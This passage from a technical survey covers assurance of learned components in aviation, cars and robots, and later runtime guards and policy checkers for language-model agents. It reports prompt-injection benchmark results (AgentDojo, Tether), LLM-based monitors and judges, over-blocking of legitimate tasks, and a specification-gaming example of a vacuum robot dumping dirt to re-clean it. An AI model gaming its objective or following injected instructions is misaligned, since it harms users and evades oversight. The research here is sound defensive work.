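EASA's replacement for tracing is learning assurance. Developers must give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs and small disturbances. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, the agency's objectives ask developers to:

- set quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, and check the data against them;
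- measure the model's performance on independent data that reflect the operating conditions;
- give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs;
- show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour.

Developers must also record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data through training to the installed file. If a network performs badly at dusk, an investigator can use these records to check whether the training data included enough dusk pictures. The records do not show which weights caused the error.

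The guidance applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which contains one or more learned models and the ordinary code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Existing standards still cover the rest of the aircraft. Like a module in modular verification, the constituent has its own requirements and operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls these conditions crucial to the developer's argument, because they define where the constituent must work and guide the choice of data.

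A constituent that meets all the objectives may still lack a contract that would support a proof about the aircraft. A generalisation bound usually limits average error, which is too weak for such a proof, as are the accuracy figures discussed earlier.

Regulators partly address the remaining doubt by restricting where developers may use learning. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially limit models trained on labelled data to level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data to level D. It also ruled out lowering the level of individual parts within a constituent.

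### Evidence about the process or the product

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, based on learning assurance. Its first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers may not use it above level C.

The standard arranges the work in a W shape. Developers first define, train and verify the model, then implement it as software or hardware and verify it again within the aircraft system. In the second stage, they must show that the installed model still performs like the trained one, which tests of isolated software parts cannot show.

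The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that this draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how well the finished model works. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, including expected error, sensitivity to input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then supply evidence that the installed system meets those requirements. Evidence about the finished model is closer to what a system-level argument such as ScenicProver's requires, although careful development can reduce errors.

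The FAA has tried its approach on a network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The example was deliberately easy. The function is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Reviewers can also compare the network with the slower conventional algorithm it replaces, a reference that perception networks lack.

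For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which sets out safety-related properties that developers can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. A summary of the draft lists safety requirements, data quality, protective design, testing and the evidence for the argument. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers must choose how to verify a network.

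AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for the new aviation standard. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake described earlier, used AMLAS to build their safety case.

### Where the documents stand in late 2026

Much of the aviation guidance is still provisional:

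| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | proposed June 2026, comments due by 12 August |
| EASA rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | proposed November 2025, not final in September 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published December 2024, marked for revision |
| AMLAS | published 2021 as guidance |

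EASA (2026) announced that the proposed third issue of the concept paper extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present. The proposed rules respond to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments on them closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

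The joint standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

ISO marked its road-vehicle document for revision in February 2026. It also lists two proposed follow-on parts as abandoned, the second in March.

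## Guarding an unverified module at run time

Regulators keep learned modules out of the most critical functions because the evidence about them is incomplete. Engineers can instead limit the harm a learned module can do by verifying the parts around it and letting those parts override it, so that the module itself needs no proof.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A learned controller runs the system in normal operation. A runtime monitor tracks the system's state, and a fallback controller, simple enough to verify, stands ready to take over. A switching rule determines which controller is in charge. Each control cycle has four steps:

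1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which that command would lead.
3. The switching rule checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the system carries out the command. If not, the fallback takes over from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from it, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. A state can be safe without being recoverable. A car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The system must therefore switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, which may be long before anything looks wrong.

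The fallback does not have to do the job well. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Some versions do not need a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the fallback with checks during operation. The method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

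### When a car has to brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the fallback brakes with constant deceleration b. Once the brakes act, the car needs v²/2b to stop. But the monitor only checks at intervals, and brakes take time to respond. Let τ be the longest time between a successful check and the moment the brakes act if the next check fails. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at the car's maximum rate a throughout that time. The rule can leave it in charge only if

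$$d \;>\; v\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), b = 8 m/s², τ = 0.5 s and a = 3 m/s², the car covers up to 10.4 metres before the brakes act and 28.9 metres while braking. The fallback must therefore take over 39.3 metres from the obstacle. An engineer who forgot the delay would set the limit at 25 metres. Even if the car did not accelerate, it would have only 15 metres left when the brakes acted, and would hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. On a wet road with b = 4 m/s², the correct limit is 68.2 metres.

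This calculation assumes only that the learned controller cannot accelerate faster than a. In contract terms, this assumption about the learned module is weak enough that the engine alone guarantees it, so developers can retrain the controller as often as they like without repeating the proof.

### From the model to a real robot

The proof depends on the model of the car. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback was a simple path-following formula with two settings, one slower than the other. They computed its recoverable states in advance for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per setting. During operation, the monitor only had to look up the predicted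 state, which took an average of 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

They then made the main controller faulty on purpose, for example by reversing its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The next table gives the largest deviations on circular paths in a more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip, and on the real robot.

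| How far ahead the monitor looked | Realistic simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the real robot within 1 metre in every configuration. The researchers found that margin by testing, so the proof alone no longer establishes the robot's safety. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that a threshold set from tests is not a formal guarantee. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the equations, which would let them calculate the margin.

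In the final test, the guard supervised a neural network that had learned to drive the robot by imitating a person. Over three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, never for much more than a second.

The robot's switching rule returned control to the network once the robot was well inside the recoverable region. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version switches back, and it also retrains the neural controller after it has proposed an unsafe action.

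### Shields

A Simplex switch hands over all control, whereas a shield replaces only the unsafe action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The model lists what could happen after each action but not how likely it is. The calculation treats control as a game:

1. Combine the rule and the model into one set of states, some of which break the rule.
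2. In each state, let the environment choose any event that the model permits, and then let the controller choose an action.
3. Working backwards from the states that break the rule, remove every state from which the environment could force a violation.
4. In the states that remain, allow exactly those actions that lead to another remaining state.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. A learning controller is supposed to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the water level and the heater's energy consumption.

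The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Between these limits, the controller is free to experiment. The game has only 602 states because it leaves out the heater. But if the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the model would be wrong, and opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank.

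A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can correct the learner's choice afterwards. A shield that corrects choices has to stay in place after training. If the learner receives the reward for the corrected action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. Even if the learner is penalised for unsafe proposals, it may still make them after training. Developers of software agents use similar checks on single actions, which the next section covers.

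Often no action is perfectly safe, so a shield that blocks every action with any chance of leading to a violation may block nearly everything. A shield could instead permit violations up to a fixed probability, but in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no such shield can guarantee that limit without interfering with at least one safe controller.

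A robot example illustrates their argument. The robot enters a left or a right corridor at random, each with probability 50%. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the crash probability may be at most 50%. A controller that takes only the left shortcut is within the limit, and so is one that takes only the right shortcut. A shield that allows both shortcuts would also allow a controller that always crashes. Because the shield observes only the corridor the robot has entered, it has to block one of the two acceptable controllers. Heck and colleagues also give a method that builds a shield step by step, allowing more over time without ever exceeding the limit.

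Shielding can improve a learner's performance. In small grid worlds with lava to avoid, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielded learners earned high rewards early, while an unshielded learner kept falling into the lava throughout training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learners trained only on a fixed set of recorded data. The shielded learners did better than the unshielded ones when there was little data, and about as well when there was enough. But on one of the four benchmarks, the shielded learners scored slightly below zero with the smallest datasets, which means they could still reach an unsafe state.

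### Checking the assumptions of an earlier proof

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions of an earlier proof still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this. Engineers first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and they calibrate the monitor against recorded data. Finally, they combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold and their monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

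They tested this on two simulated systems with neural controllers. In the first, a weak car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. The proof assumed a suitable starting position, suitable sensor error, and the gentler of two hill slopes. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins jammed in about a third of the runs. When the assumptions failed, the car stayed safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%.

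The next table gives the probability that a monitor was more confident in a randomly chosen safe case than in a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| first assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| weighted average of the two | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

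Every combination predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Engineers can develop the monitors separately if they combine them by multiplying their confidences, but the Bayesian combination needs recordings in which both ran together. The combined confidences were less reliable as probabilities. In the worst range, the product overstated the car's chance of staying safe by about 18 percentage points, and tuning the monitors to be more cautious hardly changed this. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on safety. Their error bounds cover only two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence.

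Newer monitors come with guarantees about false alarms. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a barrier certificate, a function B that proves a system safe with high probability. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If all this is true, a system that starts where B = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But developers often learn B from data, and the last condition may fail when the system's behaviour changes. The monitor in effect bets against that condition, starting with a stake of 1:

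$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,[\,B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\,]\big),\qquad M_0=1$$

Here x is the state and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ from earlier steps and keeps it small enough that M cannot become negative. If the condition holds, the bet does not gain on average, and an alarm triggered when M reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of going off during a run, however long the run lasts.

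Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced six kinds of fault, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, in 180 runs of three household tasks. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

| | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
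| Arm left its safe workspace | 83 runs (46.1%) | 19 runs (10.6%) |
| Arm completed its task | 12 runs (6.7%) | 10 runs (5.6%) |

Stopping the runs seems to have sacrificed little, because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks. In a simulated oscillator that the researchers had disturbed, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe, so stopping those runs would have gained nothing. To get early warnings on the arm, the researchers also accepted a looser limit on false alarms, about 27% per run, although no fault-free run raised one. With a stricter setting, the arm left its workspace in 22.2% of runs. In some failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm at any setting they tried. Stopping the arm also could not restore its ability to work, so the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the network's commands,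 after which the arm completed 56% of the faulty runs.

### What the guard can see

The braking rule works only if d is the true distance to the obstacle. If the guard takes d from the same network that failed to detect the obstacle, the road appears empty and the guard never switches.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) documents a related failure in a drone that flies by camera. A shield raised successful missions from 7 to 12 out of 36 and cut crashes from 27 to 11. But 10 of those 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone, for example backing it away from an obstacle. Of the 10 collisions, 4 were with obstacles behind the camera and 4 with obstacles beside it. In all 8 crashes whose direction the researchers could measure, the drone was moving in a direction the camera couldn't see. A revised shield reduced such cases to 2 of 7 collisions.

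One remedy is to give the guard its own sensor. A radar that measures distances up to 30 metres would support the braking rule above, on a dry road, at speeds up to about 17 m/s (61 km/h). At higher speeds the car would have to brake for obstacles beyond the radar's range, so the guard must either rely on the camera or limit the speed. As with detectors that run in parallel, extra sensors help less if they fail together. If each of two sensors works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time when they fail independently, but only 90% when they always fail together, for example because fog disables both.

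Engineers can also add a margin. If the estimated distance is never wrong by more than 5 metres, switching 5 metres earlier makes the rule safe again. The error bounds for whole runs described earlier can provide such a limit, which holds with a stated probability. A margin does not help if the perception module misses an obstacle completely.

The guard can also restrict the learned controller when perception becomes uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suggest doing this in stages, first tightening the limits, then blocking individual actions, and finally switching to the fallback. An uncertainty check will miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes a monitor that works from camera images, without access to the true state. It calculates a lower bound on how far the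 system is from breaking a requirement, and the bound is correct with a chosen probability. That probability is based on recorded runs, so it may not hold in conditions that they did not include.

### When no fallback is safe

Every guard needs an action that is safe to take when it intervenes. A car in a car park can stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. The taxiing aircraft, whose monitor came from a weakest assumption, can stop safely only while no other aircraft needs the same stretch of ground. Phan and colleagues applied their design to an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin. It cannot safely be switched off for long, so the fallback has to be a working controller.

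A human fallback can also be inadequate. In the 2018 Uber crash, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, long after the last recoverable state. When few states are recoverable, a correct switching rule gives the learned controller almost no freedom to act. Engineers then have to enlarge the set of recoverable states, for example by lowering the speed or keeping a landing site within reach.

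### Interventions change what the module meets

When a learned controller regains control, it starts from the state in which the fallback controller left the system, perhaps at an odd angle or a low speed. Such states may be rare in its training data. If it proposes another unsafe command, the system can alternate between the two controllers without making progress.

Training with the guard in place reduces this problem, but the controller then adapts to that particular guard. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that was updated during training as more data came in. In several test environments, the learner's reward fell after an update and recovered as the learner adjusted. Changing a guard after training is likely to cause a similar drop.

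Adding a guard also changes which scenes the camera captures, as any change to the controller does. Engineers who base a margin on the perception network's errors therefore have to measure those errors with the guard switched on.

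## When the learned module is a language model

Each learned module so far had one job, such as estimating a distance or steering a robot. Whoever deploys a language model sets its task in a prompt written in ordinary language, so the same model may answer customers in one system and edit code in another. Its input and output are free text, so neighbouring modules have no fixed list of quantities to rely on. It can also work as an agent, choosing tools, such as a search or a payment function, and acting on their results. One module then perceives, plans and acts, with no object list passed between these steps.

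*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that classical software contracts do not transfer directly to such modules because prompts replace typed interfaces and the same prompt can lead to different behaviour each time. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* avoids the first problem by using the quotient operation from the first section to derive the agent's contract from the system's, but someone still has to check whether the agent meets that contract.

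### A valid format can hold a false answer

Developers often make free text predictable by imposing a schema, a list of named fields with a type for each. In constrained decoding, a program blocks any piece of text that would break the schema as the model generates its output, so the output always matches the schema.

Suppose a customer asks about cancelling booking B17. The schema requires a booking number and a yes-or-no field for whether the customer has confirmed. The model outputs booking B71 and "yes". Both fields have the right type, but the booking belongs to somebody else and the customer hasn't confirmed. The cancellation module relies on the message being true, which the schema doesn't guarantee because it only constrains the message's form.

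In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls on a standard test of tool calls, and imposing the schema changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored form and content separately and still found 13 answers with wrong content after ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters.

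A schema prevents some failures. In *MASLab* (2025), format errors caused between 22% and 57% of one multi-agent method's failures, depending on the benchmark. Constrained decoding could remove many of these errors, but it would not correct the wrong answers that made up the rest of the failures.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They call it the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. The models act as assistants that interpret and suggest, without controlling the vehicle directly:

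1. A model turns sensor data or text into an explicit world model, such as a list of objects with their positions and relations.
2. Interface contracts, like those described earlier for perception modules, fix what each entry means.
3. Symbolic reasoning and planning work from the world model.
4. Independent programs, such as theorem provers and simulators, check whatever has a formal definition of correctness. Their objections go back to the model, which tries again.
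5. A Simplex-style monitor and fallback controller limit what reaches the vehicle.

An explicit world model can still be wrong, for example if it leaves out a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues treat this gap between the symbols and the physical world as one of four open research problems.

Their paper is a research agenda that grew out of a seminar, and it contains no experiments. Other work supports several parts of it. Network verifiers and Simplex guards already exist, as earlier sections described. A system called TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result, and builds driving tests from it. SAFE does something similar with accident reports. In NeuroSymLand, a drone applies symbolic rules to the output of its perception network before choosing where to land. These studies cover separate parts, and combining their evidence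 to support a claim about a whole system is another of the four open problems. Zheng and colleagues would begin with tasks that have an independent checker and leave the direct verification of general-purpose models until last.

### The model proposes and a checker decides

If a small trusted program can check the language model's answer, nobody needs a specification of the model, because the checker accepts or rejects the answer regardless of how the model produced it.

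An example comes from Lean, the proof-checking language that ScenicProver also uses. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and proved a theorem about the new code. In ordinary notation, it is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell))=d\qquad\text{for every compression level }\ell\text{ and all data }d\text{ under }2^{30}\text{ bytes}$$

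As with the agent-written proofs in ScenicProver, nobody has to trust the AI, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. De Moura points out that other people can also export a proof and check it independently.

The theorem covers less than a user might expect of a compression library. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so it does not prove that files become smaller or that the program can open files compressed by other software. The test suite may give evidence about those points. De Moura's talk in March 2026 described the proof as covering every possible input, but the theorem quoted in May covers only inputs up to about a gigabyte.

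Correctness in this pattern depends on the checker and on whether the stated theorem is the one people intended. A language model can also draft the theorem, as the next section discusses, but then someone has to judge the draft.

### Rules on tool calls

Most tasks people give agents have no theorem to prove. But an agent changes the world only through its tool calls, and a program can check each call before carrying it out. This works like a shield, except that the rules come from an organisation's written policy instead of a model of physics.

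In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses two types of rule, each with a list of tools and a condition from a fixed vocabulary. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. If the program lacks the fact it needs, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so preconditions are safer for matters such as user consent. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if a malicious document leads the agent to state that the user has approved a payment, the program ignores that statement.

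Some violations appear only over several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is acceptable. Tether therefore attaches a confidentiality label to every file. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, uses the operating-system calls to work out what the command read, wrote or sent, and updates the labels. The overwritten report takes on the inventory's label, so a rule that permits uploads of only public files blocks the second upload.

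A rule that only blocks calls cannot make an agent do something it has neglected. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) addresses this for in-car assistants. Under one policy, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must also close every window that is more than 20% open. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program works out which two must close and sends the model that list. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes such duties as assume-guarantee contracts over the sequence of tool calls. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. A contract stays open while a duty is outstanding, because a later call could still fulfil it.

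### Checking the rules themselves

Someone has to translate the policy into rules, and Yu and colleagues had a language model do it. They sampled its output five times and kept the rules that appeared in a majority of samples. Many of the candidate rules could not work. For example, a retail policy said to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past this step.

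A program can find such defects by comparing names, without a theorem prover. For each rule, it checks whether some available tool can satisfy the condition, whether the rule blocks that same tool, and whether the guarded tools take the arguments that the condition reads. These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline policy and 7 of 53 for a retail policy. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

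The program checks most of these points one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other. It also cannot verify that a rule matches the policy's meaning. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate, yet it passed every check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

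Tether allows stronger conclusions, because users can prove properties of a whole policy in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven for their policy of 24 rules, each for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never reach the agent. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let T be the highest label the agent has been exposed to, and L(f) the label of file f. Reading f changes T to

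$$T'=\max(T,\,L(f)),\qquad\text{allowed only if } L(f)\le\text{Sensitive}$$

If T is at most Sensitive before the read, it is at most Sensitive afterwards. Receiving data from the network has the same condition, and no other action changes T, so T can never reach Secret. The full proof also shows that data cannot lose their label, for example through copying. The proof depends on Tether detecting every copy. If a program copied a secret file by a route that Tether missed, the copy would keep a harmless label and the agent could read it.

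### Violations, task success and false refusals

Yu and colleagues tested their rules on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests under a written policy while a second model plays the customer. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because measuring with the enforced rules would have been circular.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
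|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The changes in tasks completed could be due to chance, although the airline agent succeeded significantly more often on two, three or four attempts in a row. Blocking calls can help an agent because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task, whereas after a refusal the agent can try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) had reported the same effect with a few hand-written checks, which raised one model's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

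Most of the blocked calls lacked the customer's confirmation, and the figures depend on what counts as confirmation. If a single "yes" can confirm several announced changes, the violation rates without rules fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gain in violation-free retail tasks almost disappears.

False refusals are harder to count. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over the unprotected agent's conversations, the hand-written set matched all 228 airline refusals and 153 of 159 retail ones. But both sets had a rule that blocked every change to a basic-economy booking, although the airline policy prohibits changing the flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin. A review of 43 airline refusals in otherwise successful runs found four that were clearly wrong, all from this rule.

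The rules can reduce task success much more where legitimate work resembles an attack. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On its banking tasks, the rules cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment the attacker had asked for, because the rules allow payments to anyone the customer has paid before. On the office-messaging tasks, correcting one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 runs to none, but cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The corrected rule requires the user to have named the recipient, but in ordinary office work an agent often learns the recipient from a message.

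For coding agents, Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with a monitor based on a language model, using recorded runs from two benchmarks.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Language model with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Language model given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These runs contain only actions that Tether can model, which favours it. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may block harmless work more often on unfamiliar tasks.

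### Systems of several language models

Developers also divide tasks among several language-model agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, each of which relies on what the others write. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interactions between agents can amplify the failures of single agents and create failures that no agent has alone.

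Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six human experts helped develop a list of 14 failure types from records of the agents' work. Human annotators who labelled records with this list agreed with one another at 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same list agreed with the humans at 0.77. The full collection has 1,642 records.

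| Group of failures | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design and specification | about 44% |
| Coordination between agents | about 32% |
| Checking of results | about 24% |

Better specifications would not have prevented all the failures in the 44%, because that group includes agents that ignored a clear instruction, repeated steps or did not recognise when to stop. The third group shows that adding a reviewer is not always enough, because reviewing agents often checked superficial things, such as whether code compiled, and did not test whether it did what the user wanted. Redesigning the agents' roles and workflow raised success rates, but many failures remained.

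Later studies found similar problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked together on forecasts. In one case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts and talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In contract terms, the later agents relied on an assumption that nobody had discharged.

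*MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, which makes the cause hard to trace. It also found that several language models disagreed about the detailed causes when assessing the same final answers. Shares like those in the table above may therefore depend partly on which model does the labelling.

Rules on tool calls can extend to several agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that records which events influenced others, so it can block one agent's action because of something another agent read. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the number of successful trials on six selected customer-service tasks from 52 to 88 out of 90. It controls where information goes, but it does not make agents settle their disagreements correctly.

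### Requirements without a checker

Many requirements on language models have no checker. A user who asks whether to accept a job offer wants helpful advice, and no program can compare the answer with a definition of helpfulness. Harmful actions can be just as hard to define. Tether cannot detect an agent that inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues left some benchmark runs out of their main results. Of those they could still replay, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a person or another model to read the content.

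The usual proposal is to have a second language model judge the first. Rules in *Sapien* (2026) can pass a condition written in ordinary language to a language-model classifier. Yu and colleagues built a verifier that reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data. On the airline tasks, it nearly matched the task success of their rules (47.2% against 47.6%), but runs took 74% longer. With a smaller model as the verifier, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 16%, half the share with the rules.

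But the judge is another learned module without a specification. Yu and colleagues asked a leading model to judge 160 tool calls that their hand-written rules had already classified, in a sample with extra violations. Even when the model saw only the policy clauses that the rules covered, it agreed with the rules about half the time, no better than chance. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the policy. The judge was wrong about recorded facts in 30, the rules were wrong in three, and one remained unresolved. Booking records could settle many of these disputes, but there are no comparable records for checking advice about a job offer.

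Developers can measure how often a judge agrees with people, but this figure is an average and has the same weaknesses as a detector's accuracy figure. A judge also adds little protection against mistakes it shares with the model it checks. Both may have learned the same misconception from similar training data, just as the same fog can disable two sensors.

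## Specifying what the whole system should do

Every verification result has the form that Russell and colleagues write as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still fail its users, either because φ is false in the real world or because the system satisfies ψ but behaves in a way nobody wanted.

The usual example of a wrong ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggests a better requirement, based on how clean the floor is, but a robot could satisfy that requirement by locking everyone out of the room.

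No proof can rule out such mistakes. Proving that ψ captures what people want would require a second formal statement of what they want, and engineers who had a reliable one would already be using it as ψ. Engineers can only compare ψ with less formal sources, such as the law, people's judgement of particular cases, or recordings of how people behave. Driving is a useful example because it has all three.

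### A formula for following another car

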